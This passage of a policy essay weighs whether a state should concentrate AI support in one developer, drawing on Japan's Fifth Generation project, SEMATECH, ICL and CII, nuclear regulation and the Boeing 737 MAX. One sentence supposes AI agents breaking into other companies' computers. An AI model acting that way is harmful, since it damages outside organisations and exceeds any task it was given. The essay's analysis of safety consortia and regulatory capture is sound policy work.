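A specialised machine loses its initial speed advantage over general-purpose machines while engineers are building it. ICOT's sequential machines quadrupled in speed every three years. If ordinary processors improve at that rate, a design that is ten times faster than they are when it is proposed has no advantage after five years. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, thought that specialised hardware should help with logic in principle, but that general-purpose machines might improve enough to cancel the benefit before it was ready.

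According to ICOT, its largest machine made 156 million inferences a second with 512 processors, or about 0.3 million each. In November 1993 ICOT released a version of KL1 for ordinary workstations, and one made by the American company DEC reached 3.7 million inferences a second, about as fast as twelve of ICOT's processors. On paper, 42 of these workstations would have matched the whole machine, though they would have lost some speed passing work between them.

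The project's operating system and all its major programs were written in KL1 and ran only on ICOT's hardware, which hardly anyone outside the project had. Meanwhile, other researchers and companies were moving to workstations that ran Unix, a widely used operating system. Uchida reports that a committee MITI had set up to assess the results rated them highly as research but found them too far from the market's needs for companies to sell within a few years. MITI then paid 2.6 billion yen for two more years of work, mainly to move the software onto commercial computers.

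The project had regular reviews. According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, ICOT wrote the detailed plan for each stage at the end of the previous one, and MITI was supposed to set the budget based on results. The project also changed direction when it had to, replacing Prolog with KL1 because Prolog had no good way of running many steps at once. KL1 was faster but lacked the automatic search through alternatives that had made Prolog attractive. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) notes that researchers in other countries did the work on running Prolog itself in parallel.

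The reviews did not revisit the commitment to logic programming and special hardware, although Furukawa acknowledged that nobody had done systematic research based on Prolog before the project began. When the first stage ended, MITI had spent only about 15% of the eventual total. It could still have put part of the remaining 46 billion yen into a rival approach, such as neural networks, or into running logic languages on commercial processors.

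The project measured success in inferences per second, which made this harder for MITI to see. That figure measured how quickly a logic machine did logic, but not whether a customer would be better off with one. Warren's *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* recommended testing this by comparing ICOT's applications with the best conventional programs that took a similar effort to write.

### Was it a success as basic research?

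Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics have judged the Fifth Generation project by the wrong standard. They say the project was meant to provide publicly funded basic research for the benefit of the international community, not to make Japanese industry more competitive, and that it achieved this aim.

There is good evidence that the Fifth Generation project had scientific aims, but it is too strong to say that it never had commercial ones. Furukawa records that the planners wanted to stop catching up with foreign technology and contribute to science, and that they accepted the risks. ICOT published its results, welcomed foreign researchers and gave its software away, which a ministry that mainly wanted to capture a market would be unlikely to have done. However, *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* says that MITI started the project to boost Japan's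 computer industry, and the companies that lent their engineers must have hoped for something they could sell.

The training was valuable. About 30 of the researchers moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992), who had worked at ICOT, describes engineers from different companies working together and an unusually large number of doctorates. Some staff later changed employers, which was rare in Japan at the time. In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997) consider a temporary institute with borrowed staff an effective answer to the lack of movement between employers. They rate the spread of knowledge as the project's most important benefit, but doubt whether it should be a model for others. Tick proposed a permanent institute of computer science instead, which could train people without having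 to deliver a machine by a deadline.

Most of the favourable reviews came from supporters of the project, which makes their criticisms more convincing than their praise. In June 1992 MITI officials and company laboratory chiefs attended an evaluation workshop in Tokyo. Shapiro (1992), whose own logic language had influenced ICOT's, compared the event to psychological warfare, in which one member of the "Logic Programming Mafia" after another praised the project and urged MITI to extend it. Most of these supporters thought the hardware less important than the software, and some called the heavy spending on it a mistake. Warren, a pioneer of Prolog, called the project a considerable success but thought it had put too much effort into hardware and operating systems.

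Stevens's *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* gives the best defence of the gamble. It found that the special hardware had no performance advantage, but noted that only Japan had been willing to pay to find out. That negative result had some value, since other countries could avoid the same path, but it would have been more useful if MITI had tested an alternative alongside the special hardware. If the project was basic research, Nelson's case for parallel work applies even more strongly. The engineers who earned doctorates through the project could have done so just as easily if the work had been spread across three kinds of machine.

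The project's openness did not reassure other governments. Partly in response, American companies formed a research consortium called MCC, and the US Defense Department began a large programme on intelligent systems. A 1992 New York Times report, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, describes both. The project also prompted Britain's Alvey programme and the European Commission's ESPRIT, according to Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. These governments and companies reacted to an ambition announced in 1981, years before anyone could tell whether it would work. A state that announces a national AI developer should expect similar reactions, even if it publishes everything.

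### Why the chip project did better

MITI's earlier project on very large-scale integration (VLSI), which packs many more components onto a chip, ran from 1976 to 1980. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, five competitors (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) sent researchers to a joint laboratory, as did a state laboratory.

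The joint laboratory's goal was much nearer-term than ICOT's. Everyone in the industry knew that customers would buy memory chips that held more data, and roughly what such chips would look like. The difficulty was making them, especially printing finer patterns on silicon. All five firms needed that technique, so the joint laboratory tried several methods. Each firm then designed its own chips in its own laboratories and competed with the other four to sell them.

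The firms also paid for more than half of the work, whereas MITI paid for all of ICOT's research. A company spending its own money on a project has a reason to object if the work seems unlikely to produce anything useful. ICOT's members had less at stake and could ignore the results, as most of them did.

By the early 1980s Japanese companies led the world in 64K memory chips, which held about 64,000 bits each. The Computer History Museum's *1978* credits this lead to the VLSI programme and the commercial phase that followed. The programme was probably not the only cause, since the companies were investing heavily anyway and were known for reliable chips. The programme also caused serious trade friction with the United States, where chipmakers later formed their own consortium, SEMATECH.

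Japan's chip companies did virtually no joint research for the rest of the 1980s, according to an account published by the National Academies, yet they remained strong. When the industry slumped in the 1990s, the government returned to joint research. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, calls the result "an armada of projects" modelled on VLSI. Japan did not regain its lead. By then its companies were no longer catching up on a product that everyone could describe in advance, and they couldn't work out what to make next by sharing a laboratory.

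### One computer maker per country

Britain and France had each tried something different. In the mid-1960s IBM sold most of the world's computers, and both governments feared depending on it. France had two further grievances. General Electric, an American company, had taken control of Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964, and the US government had held up the export of a powerful computer that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme.

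In 1966 Charles de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a national computing plan. Two small French computer makers merged to form the plan's chosen firm, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII). In 1968 Britain's Ministry of Technology, under Tony Benn, arranged the merger that created International Computers Limited (ICL). The state took about a tenth of ICL's shares and promised £13.5 million for research.

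A merger combines companies faster than it combines their products. ICL inherited two families of computers that could not run each other's programs. Customers had written years of software for both, so ICL had to keep supporting them while it designed a third family to replace them. The new machines appeared in 1974, with £40 million of public aid. By then, IBM had been selling a single compatible family for almost ten years.

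Both governments also bought from their champions. The British government generally bought its large computers from ICL without asking for competing bids, until European and international trade rules ended the practice around 1980. The French government steered ministries and state companies towards CII. Such orders give a young company a dependable income. They also remove the best evidence of whether its products are any good, because customers who aren't free to leave will stay even if the products are poor.

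ICL made profits for much of the 1970s. Recession and a strong pound hit it at the start of the 1980s, and in 1981 the government had to guarantee £200 million of its loans. A firm like this has a soft budget constraint, because its largest customer can't run its offices if the firm fails. ICL survived by turning to Fujitsu for chip technology. The British company STC bought ICL in 1984, and Fujitsu bought 80% of it in 1990.

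CII built its first large computers to American designs, under licence. In 1973 it joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in Unidata, an alliance meant to become a European rival to IBM. The French government withdrew in 1975 and merged CII with Bull, which the American company Honeywell then controlled. CII was supposed to free France from American suppliers, but nine years after the Plan Calcul began, Honeywell was to own 47% of the merged firm. The state nationalised the firm in 1982 and had to put in billions of francs more in the following decade.

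State favour is not to blame for all of this. General Electric and RCA, two of America's largest electronics companies, gave up making mainframe computers in 1970 and 1971 because they couldn't compete with IBM either. ICL lasted longer than both. Without support, Britain might have lost its main computer maker ten years earlier, along with the jobs and skills.

Japan is a better comparison, because it too faced IBM and protected its industry. In the early 1970s MITI encouraged six computer makers to form three pairs for research, but the companies stayed independent and competed for customers. Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC all became strong producers. Japan's home market was larger than Britain's or France's and could more easily support several firms, so competition doesn't fully explain their success. But Britain had put its large-computer industry into one firm to keep it British, and one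 of Japan's competing firms eventually took that firm over.

### Firm, programme or method?

A state can commit to one firm, one research programme or one technical approach. These are separate decisions, and governments have combined them in different ways.

| Case | One firm? | One research programme? | One technical approach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | No, rival firms lent staff | Yes | Yes, logic programming on special machines |
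| VLSI | No, five firms competed | Only for shared manufacturing methods | No, the laboratory tried several |
| ICL | Yes | No, the firm chose its own | No, it began with two product families and designed a third |
| CII | Yes | Partly, under the Plan Calcul | No, it used licensed and French designs |

A government that concentrated its AI support would commit to one firm. It need not also commit to one research programme or technical approach, and would be unwise to do so, because AI methods change quickly. Neural networks overtook other methods of image recognition in 2012. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Training on human ratings made chatbots popular in 2022, and in 2024 developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. An eleven-year plan written in 2013 would not have included the last three of these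 developments.

A commitment to a technology isn't always a mistake, but it is safest when it is broad. A state that had backed neural networks in general in 2012 would still have been right in 2026. A contract to build "capable general-purpose models" lets the developer change its methods, while specifying a particular model design or a custom chip repeats ICOT's error. Developers need that freedom. OpenAI, for example, worked on game-playing systems and a robot hand in its early years and became a leader only after it turned to large language models.

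Leaving the method to the developer solves only part of the problem. A government that funds one developer may end up backing a single approach without having decided to, because the developer's managers choose the method and no other publicly funded team is trying anything else. If it funds several, it learns that one has chosen a poor method when another does better. In the United States, private rivals would still provide that comparison. A country with no other frontier developer would have to look abroad, and foreign developers keep many of their methods secret.

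Safety methods are likely to go out of date as well. A grant agreement from 2021 might reasonably have specified tests for offensive or false answers, since models then mostly produced text. By 2026 the developer would also have needed to stop its agents from breaking into other companies' computers. A state that fixes the tests in advance could find, as MITI did, that its recipient has met a target that no longer matters.

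## What did SEMATECH achieve by supporting rivals together?

Japan's joint chip project helped its companies overtake American ones, and in 1985 Japan became the world's largest chip producer. In 1987 fourteen American companies, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, responded by copying the method. They formed SEMATECH, a consortium for research on chip manufacturing, and the US Defense Department paid about half the cost. The government avoided choosing one company to support, but it had to get fierce competitors to work together.

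### Why the chip makers joined forces

American firms designed good chips but were worse than Japanese firms at making them. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said that American plants got 80% to 90% of their silicon wafers through the production line, while Japanese plants got 98% through. He said Japanese plants also turned out two to three times as many wafers in a given time with the same equipment. Most of the American industry lost money in 1986, and the Defense Department feared that its weapons would come to depend on foreign chips.

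Only American-owned firms could join SEMATECH, which had a budget of about $200 million a year. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, but no less than $1 million and no more than $15 million. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff, for six to 30 months each. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that SEMATECH could not sell chips and that members could still do any research they liked on their own.

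SEMATECH's members chose the research. GAO, Congress's audit office, explained in *Federal Research* (1992) that Congress had deliberately limited the Defense Department's power to change it. DARPA, the department's research agency, attended board meetings but was not a member. Its funding gave it some influence. Before paying anything in 1988, it made SEMATECH promise to provide a detailed operating plan and devote at least 20% of spending to outside research.

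GAO considered industry leadership one of SEMATECH's strengths because the members knew their own weaknesses and paid half the costs. That reasoning is less convincing for AI safety. A chip maker suffers when its factory works badly, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the developer.

### From a shared factory to shared tools

The founders planned to spend more than 80% of the budget inside SEMATECH, mostly on an experimental factory in Austin, Texas. Members would perfect new production methods there and take them back to their own companies. Moore recalled plans for two production lines, one using a memory design from IBM and the other a design from AT&T.

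This didn't work. Engineers could learn little about mass production without mass-producing something, and SEMATECH was not allowed to make commercial products. Some members had joined to receive the next generation of technology, others to do joint research on manufacturing. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991) that members also kept their best engineers at their own companies. According to *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998), the main reason for the change that followed was that members competed on their production processes and were reluctant to reveal them to one another.

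Meanwhile, the American companies that made chip-making equipment were in trouble. Their share of world sales fell from 69% in 1983 to 61% in 1988, according to an earlier GAO report. An internal SEMATECH study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. In 1989 SEMATECH began to shift its money towards those suppliers. By 1991 about half of its budget went to outside research, and it was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity.

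When a supplier improved a machine, every member benefited without having to reveal its own manufacturing process. Members also agreed on common ways to test equipment and calculate the full cost of owning it. Of 26 suppliers that GAO interviewed, 23 said their relations with the chip makers had improved. Once members started talking to each other, many found that their trade secrets were similar.

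Suppliers worried that their designs might leak to competing suppliers through the consortium. SEMATECH therefore moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites and generally let them keep the resulting intellectual property.

*SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) describes SEMATECH's new aims as more modest but credits them with significant tangible results. By mid-1992 SEMATECH was on schedule to make state-of-the-art chips using only American equipment by the end of the year. It had not achieved its original goal of regaining world leadership in manufacturing, because Japanese plants still got more working chips from each wafer.

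### Did members cut their own research?

Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH members with non-members, using the accounts of 71 companies from 1970 to 1993. The data included only six of the fourteen founding members. After SEMATECH began, research spending rose from 10.5% to 11.4% of sales at those six, and from 7.4% to 11.3% at the other firms. After adjusting for each firm's age and usual level of spending, and for conditions in each year, Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership had reduced research spending by 1.0% to 1.8% of sales. A reduction of 1.4% of the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion is about $300 million a year.

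A fall in research spending can be good if it comes from firms no longer duplicating each other's work. Suppose fourteen firms each spend $10 million on testing the same machine. If SEMATECH tests it once for $10 million, the firms save $130 million in total and learn just as much. But the firms would gain from sharing the test even without public money, so Irwin and Klenow concluded that such savings do not justify a subsidy. They saw a better case for a subsidy if it got firms to do research that they would otherwise avoid because rivals would benefit too, in which case members' research spending should have risen.

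The government may also have paid for work that the members would have done anyway. That could explain only part of the estimated fall in research spending, which was three times the subsidy of about $100 million a year. The rest could reflect less duplication or less research overall. Irwin and Klenow's productivity figures might have settled the question, but they were too erratic to show any effect.

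The estimate is unreliable. For *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of figures in their main table, and one estimate published as a fall of about one percentage point was really about a hundredth of a point. Twelve of the 71 companies did not make chips. Using better data that ran to 1998, Flamm and Wang still found signs that members had cut their research somewhat, but they could not estimate the size of the cut precisely.

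They also pointed out that sharing can increase research. Suppose two firms each need to do $60 million of preliminary work before starting their own $50 million project, which would earn $100 million. Alone, each would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they share the preliminary work, each pays $30 million for it and earns a $20 million profit, and total research spending rises from zero to $160 million. Shared safety tests could have the same effect on a small AI developer that can't afford to build its own.

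### Was it worth the money?

Members generally thought SEMATECH was worth the money. Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production. SEMATECH later claimed that its members earned an annual return of 540%, according to the trade publication Silicon Semiconductor. In an independent study, Link, Teece and Finan calculated members' returns on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. But Flamm and Wang note that members had never kept consistent records of the benefits, so the figures members gave were partly guesses. When a company would not guess, the study counted the benefit as zero, which probably made the average return too low.

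Moore compared the public investment, about $850 million in all, with tax revenue, saying that Intel alone was now paying more than that in tax every quarter. His argument depends on SEMATECH having caused Intel's success, but Intel had left the main memory market in the mid-1980s and made its money from microprocessors.

SEMATECH's contribution to the recovery of the American industry is just as hard to measure. The dollar fell sharply at about the same time, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A 1986 trade agreement with Japan limited foreign competition, and microprocessors, in which American firms were strong, became more important than memory chips. Profits began to recover in 1988, before SEMATECH's research could have had much effect.

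After the subsidy ended, the members kept paying for SEMATECH, and paid more than before. This is better evidence of what SEMATECH achieved than any of the estimates above. The members must at least have found it useful, although this doesn't show that taxpayers got a good return.

### The firms outside and the end of federal money

SEMATECH's dues favoured large companies. A firm with chip sales of $20 million would have paid the $1 million minimum, or 5% of its sales, while a firm with sales of $3 billion would have paid the $15 million maximum, or 0.5%. GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers that had not joined. Most said they couldn't afford to join, and the ten firms had generally gained little or nothing from the research. Even so, half of the executives thought SEMATECH was making the American industry at least moderately more competitive.

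T. J. Rodgers, who ran Cypress Semiconductor, complained that some equipment contracts sent SEMATECH's money back to its own members. SEMATECH said its members received 4% to 5% of the $160 million in contracts. Robert Graham of Novellus, an equipment maker that had no SEMATECH contracts, told the Los Angeles Times that SEMATECH acted as a "kingmaker" by choosing one company for each technology, usually the biggest. A consortium can therefore avoid favouring one of its members and still favour some suppliers over others. If AI developers jointly hired one company to test their models, that company's competitors could make the same complaint.

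LSI Logic and Micron left SEMATECH in 1992 and Harris left in 1993, complaining that it had turned from developing advanced production methods to giving money to equipment companies. Members could leave with two years' notice, which put some pressure on the consortium to stay useful.

The government had promised SEMATECH money for five years, but GAO found in 1992 that it had never set criteria for stopping. Congress extended the funding. In 1994 SEMATECH itself announced that it would give up the subsidy, which surprised people in Washington, according to Moore. Federal funding ended in 1996. SEMATECH's members were willing to pay for it to continue, whereas Concorde's makers had no comparable way to carry on without the state.

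By then SEMATECH had already begun to work with foreign companies. It decided to do so in 1995 because chip makers wanted to move to larger wafers, and developing the new machines, at an estimated $10 billion or more, was too expensive for American firms alone. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size and found that it cost them more than they gained. This time thirteen American, European, Korean and Taiwanese companies paid about $2 million each to start a joint programme of standards and equipment tests. The previous generation of factories had used ten incompatible systems for carrying wafers. The thirteen companies and a parallel Japanese consortium agreed to accept only two.

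### What could AI developers share?

The closest equivalent for AI would be a body that develops safety tests and security methods while its members build competing models. If members paid 1% of sales, as they did at SEMATECH, OpenAI alone would owe more than $400 million a year, twice SEMATECH's whole budget before adjusting for inflation.

| What developers could share | How it would help | What a competitor might learn |
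|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Developers can compare results and find each other's blind spots | How capable an unreleased model is, if the results come too |
| Incident reports | Others can look for the same failure | What the developer is building and when it will be ready |
| Security practice | Thieves find fewer easy targets | Where the developer's own defences are weak |
| Basic safety research | Small developers get methods they couldn't afford to invent | Ways to make models more useful as well as safer |

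Safety knowledge should be easier to share than product knowledge because a developer loses little when a competitor becomes safer. It may gain, since a severe accident at one company could harm everyone or lead to strict rules for the whole industry. Developers have less incentive to share knowledge that prevents small failures, because they can win customers from a careless competitor.

The last column of the table shows where the two kinds of knowledge overlap. For example, training a model on human ratings can teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but the same technique made chatbots popular. A method that stops an AI agent from misunderstanding its instructions would also help sell the agent. Developers will probably be as reluctant to share such methods as chip makers were to share their production processes. It would be better to start by sharing tests of whether a model helps with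 biological weapons, or ways to detect a spy.

SEMATECH at first gave its members exclusive use of new equipment for a year, and later gave them only the right to receive it first. A safety consortium should not give its members exclusive or early access to its methods, because the public gains most when the least careful developers get them too. Some details should remain private, such as a working technique for getting past a model's safeguards.

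Less duplication would also have a drawback for AI safety. Fourteen chip makers may need only one good test of a machine, but a second safety team may notice a danger the first missed. If developers cut their own safety work when they joined a consortium, as SEMATECH's members apparently cut their research, they could save money but leave more flaws undiscovered. A government that subsidises joint safety work could require each member to maintain its own safety spending.

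*Collaborative R&D*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, warns that a shared view of where a technology is going saves money but can lead everyone in a young field to overlook a better approach. It also finds that most industry-led consortia, including SEMATECH, work on problems three to five years ahead. Basic research on how to control much more capable AI is young and long-term, so a consortium run by developers should not be its only source of funding.

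### How far has cooperation gone?

The leading American developers already cooperate a little. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the Frontier Model Forum, whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum supports a fund for outside safety research. In March 2025 it announced an agreement to share information, but it has published few details of how the agreement works.

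In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models. This was a useful precedent, because each could find problems that the other's tests had missed. But they tested only models that were already public, so the results came too late to stop a release. Testing unreleased models would be more valuable for safety but reveal much more to a competitor.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records. A regular exchange of incident reports would prompt such searches more often and would cover near misses that no outsider notices.

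### Would competition law allow it?

American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever the reason. For most others, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason. The federal government, the states and private companies can sue.

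Felstead thinks most joint safety work would survive such a case. Testing each other's models and exchanging incident reports are unlikely to raise serious concerns if developers leave out prices, customers and release dates. Uncertainty about the law could still deter them, and Anthropic asked regulators for clearer guidance in 2024. A developer that doesn't want to share can also use the law as an excuse.

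An agreement to pause development is much riskier because it restricts output. Felstead examines four versions of a plan by Alaga and Schuett (2023), under which developers would stop work when a model failed a test for dangerous abilities.

| How the pause comes about | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | High |
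| Each promises a shared auditor to pause when any member's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
| A law requires the pause | None |

The heads of several leading developers said in September 2026 that they supported pacing frontier development. They can say so separately, but signing a contract to do it would put them in the second row. OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem, because in it OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful project that gets close to AGI first and start assisting it. Stopping alone would probably be lawful, but assisting the other project would require an agreement, which a court might see as a restriction on output.

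Felstead suggests several remedies:

- Congress could amend the law on joint research. A 1984 act, extended in 1993, already gives research ventures the rule of reason and lets those that notify the government avoid triple damages. It excludes limits on output, so Felstead proposes a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable safety pauses.
- Congress could exempt exchanges of information about severe AI risks, as it did for cyber threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such a bill.
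- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The old ones presumed that joint research was lawful if at least three independent efforts could compete with it. A group of all the leading developers would fail that test, so new guidelines would need a separate provision for safety.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan. They can do this now, but the department may decline to say what it would do, and a favourable answer doesn't bind it later.

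The information exemption looks like the best starting point, because it covers the most urgent exchanges without letting developers agree on what to sell. Guidelines would be quicker to issue, but private companies could still sue, and a later administration could withdraw the guidelines again.

Legal permission may not be enough to make rivals cooperate fully, though. The 1984 act had already relaxed the rules when the chip makers founded SEMATECH, and it let them talk far more openly than before, but they still kept their best engineers and production secrets to themselves.

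## What happens to oversight and power when a state depends on one firm?

SEMATECH left the American government with fourteen chip makers to question and buy from. By contrast, a state that gives most of its AI support to one developer may come to rely on it for its most important models and for advice about them. The state could then find the developer hard to regulate and have little basis for judging the developer's effort. The developer's managers might also gain more political influence than anyone intended.

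### How an overseer comes to serve a firm

Stigler set out the standard theory of regulatory capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. A firm can gain a great deal if it can direct the state's powers to tax, forbid and compel. Suppose a rule moves $1 billion from 100 million households to one company. Each household loses $10, too little to make anyone study the rule, while the company could spend hundreds of millions on lobbying and still profit.

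Stigler argued that oil refiners sought import quotas instead of cash because they would have had to share the cash with every new refiner. Rivals soon absorb a subsidy, he wrote, "unless the list of beneficiaries can be limited by an acceptable device". Concentrated support is such a device, because it limits the list to one firm and safety is a respectable reason for doing so. On Stigler's theory, developers will lobby hard to be chosen, and the winner will lobby to keep the others out.

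Stigler's theory claims too much, as Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Within a decade or so, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, which his account of regulation as a barrier to newcomers didn't predict. His evidence was also thin. He showed that states where railways carried freight over long distances allowed heavier lorries, supposedly because lorries threatened those railways less. But population density could also explain this pattern, since thinly populated states would have long rail journeys and less reason to fear heavy lorries. The risk of capture therefore depends on circumstances, and with one supported AI developer, capture could build up in five steps.

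1. Officials need to know what the newest models can do. Only the developer has the unreleased models and the people who built them, so officials adopt its tests and its way of describing the risks.
2. The oversight body recruits from the developer, because few others have the experience. Some of its staff hope to work there later.
3. Public agencies come to rely on the developer's models, and the state may own shares. A delay now costs the government money and disrupts its work.
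4. The ministers who chose the developer have told the public that it is careful, so a severe finding would embarrass them.
5. When the evidence is unclear, the overseer accepts the developer's reading of it.

Nobody in this sequence has to take a bribe or even act in bad faith. The first step resembles a 1991 model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in which an agency inspects a firm for a legislature and may hide what it learns if the firm makes that worthwhile. In the model, the firm will offer more for silence when it would lose more from an honest report. A developer whose whole public programme depends on one inspection would have a great deal to lose. There is some evidence for the second step. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners were more generous to applications from firms that later hired them.

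The third step can give the state a financial reason to oppose safety measures. Suppose a three-month delay to a model would prevent $1 billion of expected harm to the public. The delay would cost the developer $3 billion in profit, but most of its customers would buy from someone else, so the country as a whole would lose little. A government without shares would gain by ordering the delay. A government with a 10% stake would lose $0.3 billion on its shares and still find the delay worthwhile, but with a 50% stake it would lose $1.5 billion, more than the harm prevented. A conscientious regulator would ignore the share price, but the finance ministry might overrule it.

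### The agency that promoted and policed nuclear power

The United States once made the same officials responsible for promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made a private nuclear industry an urgent national goal. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to keep making weapons, encourage private reactors and protect the public from radiation, according to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work. The AEC wanted rules that kept people safe without holding back the industry's growth, which the NRC's *History* admits was difficult.

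The two aims soon clashed. In 1956 a group of electricity companies wanted to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. The AEC's own safety advisers said they didn't have enough information to be sure it would be safe. The AEC allowed construction anyway and kept the advisers' letter from the public. Ten years later part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody outside was hurt.

During the 1960s critics accused the AEC of lax rules on radiation, reactor safety and where companies could build. It had separated its regulatory staff from its promotional staff in 1961 and moved them to different sites in 1963, but both still answered to the same commissioners. In the early 1970s researchers from the AEC's own laboratories said at public hearings that they doubted the calculations behind its standards for emergency cooling. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed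 that regulation and promotion belonged in different agencies, according to the NRC. Congress passed a law abolishing the AEC that October, and the NRC began work in January 1975. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) covers the law's history.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential commission found signs that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC despite the reorganisation. More recently, the industry has complained instead that a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power gets little credit for approving a reactor and much blame if one fails. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC on similar grounds.

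The AEC's conflict of interest came from having a programme to defend, not from depending on a single company, since several firms made reactors. A government that supported five AI developers could have the same conflict, but supporting only one makes it stronger. A nuclear regulator could close one company's reactor and still believe in nuclear power, but officials who reject the only developer in their programme are close to saying that the programme has failed.

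### Boeing's inspectors at Boeing

Boeing is the only remaining American maker of large airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies its aircraft, has long lacked the staff to check everything itself. It therefore delegated some certification work to Boeing's own employees, as Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes.

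The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and the FAA had agreed to let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manual. The sensor readings were wrong on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

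After investigating the 737 MAX for 18 months, the US House Transportation Committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). In its announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The majority party's staff wrote the report, but other evidence supports its account of the FAA. In 2019 a panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions had found that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess it independently.

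Delegation also put Boeing's employees in a difficult position. In a 2016 company survey, about four in ten of the respondents who did certification work for the FAA said they felt undue pressure. An AI developer's safety staff could face similar pressure if the government asked them to certify their employer's models.

The 737 MAX complicates the arguments both for and against having rivals. Boeing hurried to match the A320neo, a more efficient version of Airbus's A320. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure among the committee's five main factors, alongside Boeing's influence over the FAA. Without Airbus, Boeing might have taken the time to design a new aircraft. It might equally have kept selling the old 737, since airlines would have had no other supplier.

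Competition created the pressure to hurry, and dependence weakened the people who should have resisted it. Concentrated support could create both problems in AI, because the recipient would still have rivals to beat and its overseer would have reasons to be lenient. An exclusive project would remove most of the competitive pressure but increase the dependence.

After the Ethiopian Airlines crash, China's aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX first, Europe's followed a day later, and the FAA waited one more day. Foreign regulators had less reason to protect Boeing, though China may also have been glad to embarrass an American company. These regulators provide a second check because each country certifies airliners for itself, and AI has no comparable system.

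### Who shapes AI rules now?

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of how AI companies influence policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic researchers, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. These are informed opinions from a small group, so they show where to look for capture but don't measure how much of it there is.

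A safety-focused developer's influence would most likely produce rules that favour some goals over others. The developer might sincerely propose rules based on its own practices, and officials would struggle to tell whether those rules suited the public or just the company.

*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) attacks a draft bill that Anthropic is promoting in Congress. Ackerman says the bill would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. His reading of this as permission to harm up to 50 people is unfair, because other laws would still apply below the threshold, and California's law on frontier AI already uses the same two figures. But somebody should still ask whether 50 is the right number, and a government that had publicly chosen Anthropic as its careful developer would find it hard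 to ask.

Senator Bernie Sanders says that the AI industry runs advertising campaigns with unlimited funds against members of Congress who start to discuss sensible regulation (杨, 2026, *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税，设立主权财富基金*). Concentrating state support in one company would give it a much stronger reason to spend on such campaigns, since it would receive all the benefit of a larger programme, though the industry's total spending would not necessarily increase.

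### Why a secure supplier may try less hard

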